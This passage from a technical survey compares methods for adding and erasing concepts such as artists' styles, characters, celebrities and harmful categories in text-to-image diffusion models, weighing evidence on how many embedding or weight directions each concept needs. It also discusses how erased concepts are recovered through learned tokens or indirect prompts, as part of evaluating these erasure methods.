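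Gal and colleagues had found no such benefit from two or three words, probably because every layer still receives all the words in a prompt, so adding words doesn't give different layers different information. Voynov and colleagues showed how much this matters by splitting two prompts between the layers. When the low-resolution layers received "green lizard" and the others received "red cube", the model drew a red lizard.

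They then repeated the experiment with 64 pairs of prompts such as "Blue car, impressionism" and "Red house, graffiti", switching layers from the first prompt to the second a few at a time. Switching the low-resolution layers was enough to change the object, while the color changed fully only after every layer had switched. Style fell in between, with every layer contributing to it. A method that removed a style from only a few layers would therefore probably leave some of it behind.

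Alaluf and colleagues let the vector vary with the noise level as well. Their method, NeTI, uses 16 layers and 50 noise levels at generation time, for a total of 800 combinations. Optimizing 800 separate vectors would be difficult, so a small network with about 460,000 parameters computes the vector for each combination. In their user study, 35 people gave each method a total of 560 ratings, from 1 to 5, for how well its images matched both the original concept and the prompt.

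| Method | What it learns for each concept | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | One vector | 2.77 |
| Voynov and colleagues | 16 vectors, one per layer | 3.15 |
| NeTI | A network that computes vectors for each layer and noise level | 3.97 |
| DreamBooth | New weights for the image model | 3.71 |

The ratings rise with the number of vectors, but NeTI also benefits from adding a second vector after the text encoder, which lets information reach the image network directly. The ratings do not separate this benefit from the effect of varying the vectors.

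In another experiment, Alaluf and colleagues isolated the effect of noise level by taking the vectors that NeTI had learned for one level and using them at all the others. Vectors from the noisiest steps reproduced a teapot's overall structure and colors but not its exact pattern. Vectors from later steps added detail, but no single noise level captured everything. The evidence is a few example pictures, but it fits the general finding that early steps set the layout and later steps determine the detail.

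These results are evidence against using the same prompt vector at every layer and noise level. They are weaker evidence against a single direction in weight space, because that direction already has separate entries for every layer. Sixteen vectors of 768 numbers can likewise be joined into one vector of 12,288 numbers. A single weight direction can less easily account for the variation with noise level, because the model uses the same weights at every noise level.

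### One artist and the range of all artists

Some studies find dozens of directions for a concept, as ELROND did for "cat", but the number depends on what varies in the data. In *Training-free Editioning of Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) built a subspace of prompt embeddings for each of nine subjects, including cats, buses and girls. For each subject they wrote 3,528 prompts by combining 21 verbs, 8 prepositions and 21 objects, as in "cat jumping on grass". They kept the principal components needed to explain 95 percent of the variance, between 27 and 34 per subject.

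Projecting any prompt onto the cat subspace makes the model draw cats, even if the prompt asks for a dog. To test this, the researchers used CLIP to classify each image as matching either the original prompt or the same prompt with the subject replaced. The average probability for the replaced version ranged from 0.84 to more than 0.99 across combinations of subspace and prompt. Each subspace has 27 to 34 directions, but this count is not the dimension of "cat" or "bus". The prompts for each subject differ only in verb, preposition and object, which come from the same lists for all nine subjects. This probably explains why the counts are so similar.

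The same caution applies to art. *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) splits the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist" into 64 directions. The method generates about 5,000 images from the prompt and finds the principal components of their CLIP embeddings. It then trains one adapter for each component, so that increasing an adapter's strength moves images along its component.

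The researchers tested how much of SDXL's artistic range these sliders covered by comparing two sets of images. They made one set with three randomly chosen sliders at a time, and the other with the names of 4,388 artists whose styles SDXL can imitate, from a list that a community of users had compiled by hand. The sliders came closer to the artists' range than 64 hand-designed Concept Sliders did. Ten sliders matched the hand-designed set, and adding more than about 40 brought little improvement. In a user study, people judged the slider images more diverse than those made with artists' names 54 percent of the time, which is close to a tie.

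These 64 directions describe how artists differ from one another, so they don't show that capturing any one artist requires 64 directions. Van Gogh could be a single point in the 64-dimensional space, and one vector from the center would reach him. The researchers acknowledge that the sliders do not correspond to individual artists, so that vector would probably combine several sliders.

The number of directions within Van Gogh's own work is a different quantity, and it matters more for blocking his style. SliderSpace's principal component analysis found less variation among images for "Van Gogh art" than for "person", which is consistent with a narrow concept filling fewer directions than a broad one. But the variation among the Van Gogh images includes subject matter as well as style, so even a precise count of directions would not give the dimension of his style.

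### A person as a point among 65,000 models

Dravid and colleagues built a weight space in which each of about 65,000 personalized models is a point. To shorten the list of 100,000 numbers that describes each model, they used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the models varied most. A person's position in the space is then a list of coordinates $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_m$ along those directions.

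To find the direction for an attribute, the researchers used labels such as "male" or "narrow eyes" for each person. A linear classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the models with a label from those without it, and the attribute's direction $n$ is perpendicular to that boundary. Editing a person's model $\theta$ then takes one addition:

$$\theta_{\text{edit}} = \theta + \alpha\, n$$

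The edit produces a new model that draws the edited person in every picture. Dravid and colleagues tested this on people they had left out of the training set, using a face-recognition network to measure how much of the original identity remained. After an edit that made the person heavier, the similarity was 0.45, compared with 0.33 for a Concept Slider and 0.29 for naming the attribute in the prompt. For narrower eyes, the scores were 0.72, 0.53 and 0.52. In a study, 25 users preferred these edits to Concept Sliders 72 percent of the time.

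The quality of a direction depended on how many principal components the classifier could use. With 100, the direction for a goatee relied on misleading cues such as skin color. With 10,000, it could also change eye color or clothes, and 1,000 gave the best results. Adding more models to the collection helped too, because directions for attributes that often occur together, such as being male and having a beard, became less alike.

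One vector can specify a person's face, but this took many more coordinates than finding an attribute's direction. When the researchers reconstructed people from single photographs, 1,000 coordinates did not produce a consistent identity. The best balance came at 10,000, and at 20,000 the model copied the source photograph too closely.

Treating each person as a single point is a simplification. The synthetic people were based on photographs of celebrities, and the same celebrity can look very different from one photograph to the next. Dravid and colleagues treated such photographs as different identities, so one celebrity may occupy several points. A developer who wanted to keep that celebrity out of a model would have to deal with all of those points.

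Styles and identities can at least be combined by addition. In one example, adding the changes from a person's model to those from a model of Pixar's style produced the person in that style, whereas adding two people's models blends their faces. The researchers' explanation is that identities share one subspace and the style lies roughly perpendicular to it. If that holds more widely, projecting out a style could leave identities largely intact, but one example is weak evidence.

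### Several vectors can produce the same attribute

A successful edit shows that a direction is sufficient to change an attribute, but other directions may work too. Baumann and colleagues found two directions in the same space that make a car look more expensive, one by subtracting embeddings and the other by training. The two have different side effects, so they are not the same vector. For age, there is also a working direction in the model's weights.

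If a developer projects out one vector that evokes a style, a user might still evoke the style with another. If the second vector lies in a different space, the projection may not affect it at all.

An experiment that adds a Van Gogh direction only needs to find one vector that works. To show that the direction is complete, researchers would have to remove it from a model that can produce Van Gogh's style and then fail to recover the style by any other route. Textual Inversion is well suited to searching for such routes because it can find vectors that no ordinary prompt would produce. An erasing method that relies on a one-dimensional adapter has to pass this harder test.

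## Removing an attribute: how many directions are needed

Several groups have removed one or more directions for artists, characters, celebrities and categories such as violence, and checked whether the concept came back. Few of them varied only the number of directions.

### One direction in every layer

*One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) argues most explicitly for one direction. Its adapter makes the same kind of rank-one edit that Perfusion uses to add a teapot, but is trained to cancel a concept. Every linear and convolutional layer of the U-Net gets its own edit, so "one-dimensional" describes each layer separately.

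Training needs only the concept's name. For the prompt "Snoopy", $c$, the model with the adapter learns to predict

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)\big)$$

where every term comes from the original model. The target is therefore the prediction for an empty prompt, pushed further away from Snoopy. Two safeguards protect other concepts. During training, a second loss penalizes changes to the predictions for other prompts. When the finished model runs, a gate scales the adapter's strength by how closely the user's prompt matches the concept's name.

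The adapter worked well for removing artists' styles. The CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match the artist's name, fell from 74.0 to 51.8 for Van Gogh, from 70.2 to 49.2 for Picasso and from 71.6 to 32.7 for Rembrandt. Of four rival methods, only ESD, which retrains part of the model's own weights, scored lower, and only for Van Gogh. An adapter trained on the single word "nudity" reduced detected nudity by 85.3 percent on a benchmark of 4,703 risky prompts.

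Snoopy was erased less completely. The CLIP score fell from 74.4 to 55.5, but CLIP still classified 80 percent of the pictures as Snoopy rather than a substitute concept, compared with 22 percent after ESD. Lyu and colleagues consider the erasure sufficient based on their example pictures.

*One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2024), the conference version, also tests adapters with more dimensions per layer in a supplement, using Mickey Mouse as the target.

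| Dimensions per layer | CLIP score for Mickey | Pictures that CLIP assigned to the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 71.94 | 2.50% |
| 1 | 63.04 | 13.50% |
| 2 | 61.96 | 15.25% |
| 4 | 62.70 | 14.88% |
| 8 | 62.01 | 16.62% |

The numbers show no clear trend, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that one dimension is enough. However, the erasure was weak in all four cases. In another experiment in the same supplement, a one-dimensional adapter with both safeguards switched off lowered the score to 45.68 and raised the share in the last column to 79 percent, although it badly distorted other characters. This suggests that the safeguards were limiting the erasure, so extra dimensions had little chance to help. The comparison also covers only one character and only prompts that name him.

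One direction per layer is still a common choice. CivitAI moderates its online image generator with several of these adapters merged into one. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) describes gated subtraction of a single direction as the standard step in methods that edit cross-attention values. *RASteer* (2026) computes a separate direction for each layer and denoising step by taking the difference between the average activations for prompts with and without the concept, so even a "one-direction" method can use many directions.

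### Two learned tokens or three

*SuMa* (Nguyen, Tran and Pham, 2025) provides the most direct evidence against a single direction. It tested five concepts using learned tokens, the word vectors that Textual Inversion produces. After one token was erased, other tokens for the same concept also stopped working if their cosine similarity to it was at least 0.6. But a different token, with a cosine similarity of only 0.3 to 0.4 to the earlier ones, could still evoke the concept.

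A cosine of 0.3 to 0.4 means that 9 to 16 percent of the surviving token's squared length lies along the erased token. This is far more than chance, because two random 768-dimensional vectors, the size used here, typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Still, projecting out the erased token would leave at least 84 percent of the surviving token's squared length.

Nguyen and colleagues then erased several tokens at once and measured how often a learned token could bring the concept back. The average recovery rate was 85.32 percent with two tokens erased and 3.21 percent with three. Because they used the same erasure method both times, this is the clearest evidence that the number of directions matters.

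These concepts may still have more than three dimensions. Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much of the remaining tokens lay in the span of the erased ones. The average cosine passed 0.6 once the span contained three tokens, but a cosine of 0.6 corresponds to only 36 percent of the squared length, so a large part of the remaining tokens may lie outside the three erased directions. Erasing three tokens was enough, apparently because erasing a token also disables vectors fairly close to it.

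Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether one vector could replace the three. They looked for the vector closest to all three tokens, which amounts to their average, and erasing it disabled all of them. This fits the geometry. If three vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.35 with one another, their average has a cosine of about 0.75 with each, well above 0.6. But the concept could still return through other tokens. A single direction can cover every description used to compute it and still miss others. Averaging several gradients for a forbidden concept carries the same risk.

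SuMa, the erasure method that Nguyen and colleagues built on these findings, treats the three tokens as the basis of a subspace in each cross-attention layer. It trains the layer to map that subspace onto the subspace of a more general concept, such as "cat" for the meme cat Grumpy Cat. It also uses the loss from concept ablation, an earlier method that trains the model to respond to a concept's name as it would to a more general word. The table gives the share of pictures in which an automatic classifier recognized the concept.

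| Concept | Original model, learned token | Concept ablation, name in prompt | Concept ablation, learned token | SuMa, learned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 86% | 6% | 79% | 5% |
| Three celebrities | 91% | 4% | 87% | 9% |
| Three characters | 97% | 0% | 97% | 17% |

The celebrities were David Beckham, Elon Musk and Adam Lambert, and the characters were Mickey Mouse, R2-D2 and Grumpy Cat. After concept ablation, the learned tokens still recovered them almost as often as in the original model, although a test with names alone would suggest that all of them had been removed. Lyu and colleagues measured the effect of extra dimensions only with names, so their comparison could not have detected this kind of failure.

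*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) later took an approach similar to SuMa's, replacing an objective that matches target vectors one by one with an objective for the whole subspace they span.

### From "Van Gogh" to "Starry Night"

People can also bring back an erased style with ordinary words that do not name the artist. In *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models from which earlier methods, including Lyu and colleagues' adapter, had erased "Van Gogh". The prompt "Starry Night" brought the style back, and "Vincent Gogh" partly did.

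Their own method, SAFER, starts with a list of prompts that ask for different objects in the style of the same artist. It models the embedding of prompt $i$ as

$$e_i = \alpha_i v_c + o_i + \kappa_i$$

where $v_c$ is the concept's direction, $o_i$ comes from the object and $\kappa_i$ is everything else. A singular value decomposition of the embeddings should then recover $v_c$ as the leading direction. For Monet's style, the first direction did explain much more of the variance than the second. In example pictures, projecting out the first direction for Van Gogh removed his style, while projecting out the second did not.

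This is good evidence for a "Van Gogh" direction in the text embeddings, but weak evidence that the direction contains the whole style. Every prompt used to find it named the artist, so a strong shared component is to be expected. The supporting derivation also sets the objects' contribution to the covariance to zero because the objects vary independently, but independent variation still adds variance.

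Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared three ways of erasing Monet's style. A direction computed from his name worked for prompts that contained only the name, but his style survived in "a painting in the style of water lily by French painter Claude Monet". A direction computed from a token learned from the painting *Water Lilies* erased the style from that prompt too, but left recognizable traces of Monet when the prompt specified the style of *Impression, Sunrise*. Adding directions from several more of his paintings removed those traces.

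SAFER builds the larger subspace one painting at a time. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are directions of length one from two paintings, it multiplies their projections:

$$P = (I - u_1u_1^\top)(I - u_2u_2^\top)$$

Projecting out overlapping directions in turn leaves part of the first behind. If the cosine between two directions is 0.6, a vector along $u_1$ keeps 48 percent of its length. SAFER's rule for choosing paintings is also odd, because it adds a painting's direction when the painting is similar enough to the starting one, although the stated purpose is to cover an artist's different styles. Chen, Zhu and colleagues don't report how many directions any artist needed.

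To score the results, they used the style network that Somepalli and colleagues trained. Lower scores mean less similarity to the artist's real paintings.

| Artist | Original model | Lyu and colleagues' adapter | Concept ablation | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Picasso | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Monet | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

SAFER has the lowest score for every artist, though its lead over concept ablation is small for Van Gogh. It is hard to tell how much style a score of 0.30 represents without a score for unrelated pictures. The table also has no column for SAFER with a single direction, so the evidence for using several directions comes from the example pictures for Monet.

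### Sixteen clusters for a broad category

*Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the number of directions should depend on how broad a concept is. A narrow concept is a single character, person or artist, while a broad one is a category that takes many different forms. In the paper's example, two existing methods for erasing violence suppressed bloodshed but left gunfights and riots.

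For each concept, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the concept was present. They generated images from both prompts and subtracted the CLIP embeddings of the images without the concept from those with it. They clustered these differences into $K$ groups and averaged each group to get a *prototype*. For each prototype, they then trained a short sequence of token vectors to match it, so that the image model could use the sequence as a prompt.

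When a user enters a prompt, the system finds the most similar prototype $p$. If it is similar enough, the system steers away from it at every step by subtracting one term from the ordinary guided prediction $\hat\epsilon$:

$$\hat\epsilon - \beta\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength.

Cai and colleagues used one prototype for an artist's style, two for a character and 16 for each broad harmful category. For seven such categories together, the share of pictures a detector flagged as inappropriate fell from 35.6 to 5.2 percent, compared with 5.7 percent for the best rival method.

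To justify using 16 prototypes, Cai and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 for "sexual" and "shocking" content. Detection rates fell as the number rose to 16. Beyond 16, erasure stayed at a similar level while the match between pictures and prompts improved again. These results support using more than one prototype for a broad category, but Cai and colleagues did not run the same sweep on an artist or a character. They chose the figures of one and two without testing alternatives.

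Using a single prototype did not erase styles especially thoroughly either. When Cai and colleagues erased the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, the pictures differed from the originals by 0.44 on the LPIPS scale. Four of the five other methods produced larger differences, from 0.47 to 0.75. A larger difference doesn't guarantee that the style is gone, but the comparison gives no reason to think that one prototype removed all of it.

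Using 16 prototypes for a broad category also doesn't mean that the category has 16 dimensions. Suppose the differences between images with and without a concept were spread evenly around a circle. They would fill only two dimensions, yet 16 clusters would describe them much better than two clusters would, because each would cover a narrow arc. Several prototypes can also point in nearly the same direction. Of the 16 for "sexual" content, four concern nudity and three concern underwear or swimwear. Since the system uses only one prototype per picture, it never removes a 16-dimensional subspace. Even a single prototype is not one fixed direction inside the model, because its steering term, like any guidance term, varies with the image and the step.

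The prototypes' content does fit the idea of separate clusters. The prototypes for violence include riots, bloodshed, police scenes and contact sports, and a direction averaged over all of them may represent none of them well.

### Artists, characters, people and categories

Cai and colleagues assume that existing methods already erase narrow concepts effectively, whereas Nguyen and colleagues present narrow concepts as the unsolved problem. They disagree mostly because they test for concepts differently. A method that blocks the name "Mickey Mouse" will pass a test that uses the name, but narrow concepts like this one reappear when the test includes learned tokens. Violence has no comparable name to block, so even ordinary prompts reveal what the method missed.

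In another test by Nguyen and colleagues, which looked for prompts made of existing words, people seemed harder to block than artists or characters. Two earlier defenses designed for this kind of test, RACE and AdvUnlearn, held the recovery rate to between 3 and 6 percent for Van Gogh's style and the three characters, but the rates for the three celebrities were 47 and 52 percent. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the subtlety of facial features.

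Characters were the hardest for SuMa to remove, with 17 percent recovered through learned tokens, compared with 9 percent for celebrities and 5 percent for Van Gogh. These differences are small, and a different classifier judged each type. The style result also comes from a single artist, so it is weak evidence about styles in general.

Removing a broad category does not always take many directions. Nguyen and colleagues found no suitable general concept to map nudity onto, so they could not apply SuMa to it directly. Instead, they pushed the subspace of learned tokens away from its original position, which reduced recovery to 12 percent but somewhat lowered image quality. That subspace is much smaller than 16 prototypes might suggest, although "nudity" is narrower than "sexual content", the category that Cai and colleagues tested.

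The number of directions needed to remove an artist's style probably depends on how varied the artist's work is. Monet's water lilies and his sunrise at Le Havre needed separate directions in SAFER's examples, while a cartoon character looks much the same in every picture. But Nguyen and colleagues needed several tokens for characters too, which suggests that variety is only part of the explanation, since a model can also produce the same appearance in several ways.

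### Missing directions or weak erasure

A concept may survive the removal of one direction because the rest of it lies in other directions, or because the method did not fully remove the direction it targeted. These causes need different remedies, and several experiments suggest that incomplete removal is often at least part of the problem.

Nguyen and colleagues kept the same kind of target subspace but changed how they erased it. Dropping the concept-ablation loss, or replacing concept ablation with UCE (which edits only the cross-attention layers), greatly changed how often learned tokens recovered the concept.

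| Concept | Full method | Without the concept-ablation loss | With UCE in place of concept ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 5% | 76% | 52% |
| Elon Musk | 9% | 73% | 49% |
| Grumpy Cat | 16% | 38% | 54% |

The choice of replacement also mattered. Mapping the target subspace onto tokens that resembled the concept too closely raised recovery from 9 to 67 percent for celebrities and from 17 to 83 percent for characters. Failing to remove a concept with one direction, or even three, therefore doesn't prove that the concept has more directions.

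Some recovered tokens may not correspond to a direction that the edit missed. In the version without the concept-ablation loss, the learned token for a celebrity produced that person in the edited model but not in the original. The edit seems to have changed which vectors produce the person, so counting such tokens would overstate the number of directions in the original model.

The adapter's gate may also explain the "Starry Night" failure. The gate sets the adapter's strength to either the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the concept's name or the share of the name's tokens that appear in the prompt, whichever is larger. "Starry Night" contains none of the tokens in "Van Gogh", so the adapter may have run at reduced strength. At full strength, the same direction might have removed the style. Similarly, when Lyu and colleagues moved their nudity adapter to another model, it failed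 on one prompt at normal strength but worked at double strength, without any new direction.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HOSE*, varied how much freedom an edit had. The "hierarchy" in their method, hierarchical orthogonal subspace erasure, consists of three groups of U-Net layers, not of directions within a concept. In each layer, the method collects the embeddings of concepts to preserve and finds the directions in which they vary little. It allows changes to the weights only along those directions. If $P$ is the projection onto them and $d$ is the difference between the embedding to erase and its safe replacement, the change is

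$$\Delta W = -\frac{W d\,(Pd)^\top}{\|Pd\|^2}$$

This form, for a single difference vector, is another rank-one edit. Several difference vectors would give a higher rank, but Wei and colleagues did not test how erasure depends on their number. They varied a threshold that controls the size of the permitted space. With a strict threshold in every layer, a detector found 178 exposed body parts in the pictures, compared with 560 for the original model. With a loose threshold in every layer, it found 54, but image quality suffered. The target was the same in both cases, so the difference shows how much the size of the permitted space can affect erasure.

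For artistic styles, Wei and colleagues reported only name-based results. Erasing Van Gogh lowered the CLIP score from 27.89 to 26.40, but it is hard to tell from this drop whether the removal was complete. They found that violence was easier to recover than nudity with one set of adversarial prompts, and suggest that abstract concepts spread over several subspaces. This is plausible, but they did not measure those subspaces. On the same prompts, HOSE left 20.0 percent of pictures harmful, while UCE and a related method left 13.6 and 11.0 percent. Other edits of a similar kind could therefore remove at least some of what remained after HOSE.

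Weak erasure also complicates any test of Kothandaraman and Pytlarz's method. At their erasure strength of 0.1, a concept could survive even if it lay entirely along the forbidden direction, so failure to remove the concept would not be evidence of how many directions it spans.

The fall in recovery from 85.32 to 3.21 percent is harder to explain by weak erasure, because the method stayed the same and only the third token was new. Still, adding a token may have made the erasure stronger. A control could replace the third token with a close copy of the first, which would keep three tokens but only about two independent directions. If recovery remained near 85 percent, the missing direction would be the better explanation. If it fell to a few percent, most of the improvement would have come from stronger erasure.

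## Removing an attribute: what else the direction carries

Extra directions help when a removal leaves part of a concept behind. But a removal can also damage other concepts, as when a model that can no longer draw Snoopy also draws Mickey Mouse badly. In that case the direction carries more than the target concept, and adding more directions does not fix this.

### How shared structure gets in

Some methods compute a concept's direction by taking the average activations for prompts with the concept and subtracting the average for prompts without it. This cancels whatever the two sets of prompts share. The difference between "a picture of a man, baroque style" and "a picture of a man", for example, contains little of the man. But subtraction cannot separate a concept from things that always accompany it. Every picture of Snoopy is also a picture of a cartoon dog, so the direction for Snoopy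 includes some of what all cartoons share. Similarly, the direction for Bruce Lee includes some of what all faces share.

The forbidden gradient of Kothandaraman and Pytlarz has even less protection, because it involves no subtraction and their example caption even lists the furniture.

Suppose three numbers describe a character: how cartoonish it is, how much it looks like Snoopy in particular, and how much it looks like Mickey in particular. Snoopy is $(4, 3, 0)$ and Mickey is $(4, 0, 3)$. Projecting Snoopy's vector out of Mickey's leaves $(1.44, -1.92, 3)$, so Mickey loses 64 percent of his cartoonishness even though the aim was to remove only Snoopy.

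### Correcting a single direction

CARE, the method in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, starts from an earlier method called AdaVD, which edits the value vectors in the cross-attention layers. AdaVD records the value vector $t$ for the target's name and subtracts the matching part of each value vector $v$ in the user's prompt:

$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{\langle t, v\rangle}{\|t\|^2}\,t$$

The gate $\delta$ is small unless $v$ and $t$ point in similar directions. CARE keeps this rank-one subtraction but replaces $t$ with a corrected direction. It takes the value vectors of $M$ concepts that the model should keep, stacks them as the rows of a matrix $B$, and computes

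$$d = \Big(\tfrac{1}{M}B^\top B + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} t$$

The matrix $B^\top B$ is large along directions where the retained vectors have large components, so multiplying by the inverse shrinks those parts of $t$. $\gamma$ controls how much they shrink. If $\gamma$ is very large, $d$ points the same way as $t$, and CARE becomes AdaVD. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, $d$ approaches the part of $t$ that is perpendicular to every retained vector, and removing it leaves all of those vectors unchanged.

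In the three-number example, Mickey is the only retained concept, both characters' vectors have length 5, and the gate is fully open.

| Direction removed | Length removed from Snoopy | Length removed from Mickey |
|---|---|---|
| Raw direction, $t$ | 5.00 | 3.20 |
| Corrected, $\gamma = 25$ | 4.78 | 1.92 |
| Corrected, $\gamma$ close to 0 | 3.84 | 0 |

A moderate correction reduces the removal from Snoopy by about 4 percent and the damage to Mickey by 40 percent. The full correction prevents all damage to Mickey but leaves Snoopy at $(2.56, 0, 1.92)$, which is a fainter Mickey. With several characters in the bank, what remains after removal would look less like any one of them.

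CARE removes one direction for each layer and each token position. The value vectors depend only on the prompt, so the same direction applies at every noise level.

The researchers tested CARE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured erasure with the CLIP score for the erased concept, where lower is better. For retained concepts, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the set of pictures made before the edit with the set made after. Lower values mean less change. The FID columns below show averages over the four or five retained concepts in each test.

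| Erased concept | CLIP score, original | CLIP score, raw direction | CLIP score, CARE | FID, raw direction | FID, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | 28.5 | 20.3 | 19.4 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Van Gogh | 29.2 | 24.9 | 23.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Picasso | 29.1 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| Monet | 29.0 | 26.3 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Bruce Lee | 30.8 | 20.7 | 18.4 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| Marilyn Monroe | 27.7 | 19.9 | 17.7 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
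| Melania Trump | 29.8 | 23.3 | 21.9 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

The corrected direction damages retained concepts less in every row and erases the target at least as well. This is good evidence that a better-chosen single direction can do some of what extra directions are meant to do. The figures for the raw direction come from the earlier AdaVD study, so differences in set-up could explain some of the gap. However, a smaller experiment with Bruce Lee tested both directions and showed the same pattern.

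The correction removes less of Snoopy in the three-number example, so it is less obvious why it would improve erasure. It may help because the gate often subtracts only part of what it should. If the gate removes 90 percent of Snoopy's vector along the raw direction, the remaining 10 percent still points exactly toward Snoopy. If it subtracts along the corrected direction instead, what remains is mostly what Snoopy shares with other characters.

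Erasing Snoopy with CARE lowered SpongeBob's CLIP score from 27.30 to 22.74 and Mickey's from 26.50 to 23.92, whereas erasing him with the raw direction left both scores almost unchanged. By this measure CARE did more damage, which contradicts the FID results. The low scores may be an error, since SpongeBob's score stayed at 27.24 when the researchers erased Mickey along with Snoopy. The retained celebrities show no such drop.

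All the erasure scores also come from prompts that name the concept. Nguyen and colleagues recovered erased concepts with learned tokens. CARE may be more vulnerable to this attack than AdaVD because it deliberately leaves the shared part of the target in place.

### Choosing what to protect

The value of $\gamma$ matters a lot. The researchers varied it for two celebrities and measured the damage on one retained person for each.

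| $\gamma$ | CLIP score, Bruce Lee | FID, Tom Cruise | CLIP score, Melania Trump | FID, Anne Hathaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30.0 | 4.1 | 29.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.10 | 30.0 | 4.4 | 29.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.20 | 17.2 | 6.5 | 21.6 | 5.1 |
| 0.50 | 17.3 | 7.6 | 21.2 | 5.6 |
| 1.00 | 17.7 | 10.1 | 21.0 | 5.3 |
| Raw direction | 19.0 | 11.7 | 22.3 | 6.9 |

$\gamma$ is described as a gradual trade-off between erasing and preserving, but its effect on erasure changes abruptly between 0.10 and 0.20. At 0.10 the model still draws Bruce Lee almost as well as before, and at 0.20 his likeness is largely gone. Using a purer direction barely weakens erasure as long as $\gamma$ stays above this threshold, but below it, protecting the retained faces prevents the removal.

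The choice of retained concepts matters too. When the target was Bruce Lee, a bank of closely related concepts gave a CLIP score of 22.88 and an FID of 9.98, compared with 17.19 and 6.53 for the standard bank, which the researchers kept separate from the target. They explain that if the retained concepts are too similar to the target, the correction protects the target's own features. The bank's size mattered much less. Two retained concepts gave a CLIP score of 17.96, and four to ten gave scores between 16.44 and 17.34.

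### The same correction in the activations

CARE's directions come from words. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, computed theirs from what the cross-attention layers produce while the model draws. They wrote 50 pairs of prompts with and without Snoopy, recorded the layers' outputs, averaged over pairs and over patches of the image, and subtracted. Scaled to length one, the result is a direction $f$, with a separate one for each layer and denoising step. During generation, the output $c$ at each patch becomes

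$$c' = c - \beta\,\max(\langle f, c\rangle, 0)\,f$$

The maximum restricts the edit to patches that contain some of the concept. Setting $\beta = 1$ would be an ordinary projection, but Gaintseva and colleagues used 2, which reverses the component, so a patch with 3 units of Snoopy ends up with −3. They chose 2 because it keeps the length of $c$ the same, and found that lower values suppressed the concept less. CASteer's success is therefore weaker evidence that the direction captures all of Snoopy than success with $\beta = 1$ would be, because pushing the picture away from Snoopy may make up for parts of him that lie in other directions.

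CASteer can remove concepts that the prompt does not name. Given the prompt "a mouse from Disneyland", the model still drew Mickey when Lyu and colleagues' adapter was used to erase him, but CASteer removed him in the example pictures. For larger models, Gaintseva and colleagues computed one direction per layer from a version of the model that generates an image in a single step, then used those directions at every step of the full model. The examples suggest that a separate direction for each noise level is not always necessary.

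However, removing the direction for one artist's style can also weaken other artists' styles. After CASteer erased Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, recognized it in 25 percent of pictures, down from 95 percent. Its accuracy for four other famous artists also fell, from 95 to 86 percent.

*RASteer* measures the overlap behind this damage. With CASteer's direction for the video-game character Sonic, the gate wrongly opened for 65 percent of the activations from pictures of Snoopy and missed 21 percent of those from pictures of Sonic. In one example, erasing Sonic turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog.

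RASteer's correction resembles CARE's. It computes a direction for each retained concept in the same way as for the target and finds perpendicular directions $U$ that span them. The overlap $o = \|U^\top f\|^2$ is the share of the target direction's squared length that lies in this span. RASteer then removes a fraction $1 - o$ of the shared part:

$$d \propto f - (1-o)\,UU^\top f$$

When the overlap is 0.1, the correction removes 90 percent of the shared part. When the overlap is 0.8, it removes only 20 percent, because removing all of it would leave a direction whose cosine with the original is 0.45. But removing so little has little effect. By the formula, 72 percent of the new direction's squared length would still lie among the retained concepts, compared with 80 percent before.

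The gains in the tests are nevertheless large. For Snoopy, the share of pictures that CLIP still assigned to him fell from 25.4 percent with the raw direction to 10.8 percent with RASteer. Mickey's FID fell from 180 with CASteer to 82 with RASteer, and his recognition rate rose from 94.6 to 99.6 percent. When the target was Rembrandt, the damage to Van Gogh's style, measured by FID, fell from 310 to 184, and the damage to Picasso's fell from 188 to 117. These values are still high, so a corrected direction for one painter still affects others considerably.

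For Van Gogh, it is hard to say how much the correction improved erasure. The recognition rate was 32.9 percent with RASteer and 33.3 percent with CASteer, but 51.7 percent in the researchers' own version without the correction. Removing the whole shared part lowered the rate to 11.2 percent and damaged other styles less. The researchers still prefer removing only part of it, because the fully corrected version had a higher CLIP score for Van Gogh, meaning its pictures stayed closer to his style by that measure. Since the two measures rank the two versions in opposite order, the case for partial removal when erasing a style is weak.

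### Protecting related concepts during unlearning

Gradients have the same problem when a developer retrains a model to remove a concept. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) removed twelve concepts one after another, as a company might if requests arrived over time. With an ordinary erasure method, the model also lost abilities it was meant to keep, and after twelve removals it no longer produced meaningful images. After the style "Abstractionism" was erased, the model got worse at generating other styles, especially those with text embeddings close to that of "Abstractionism".

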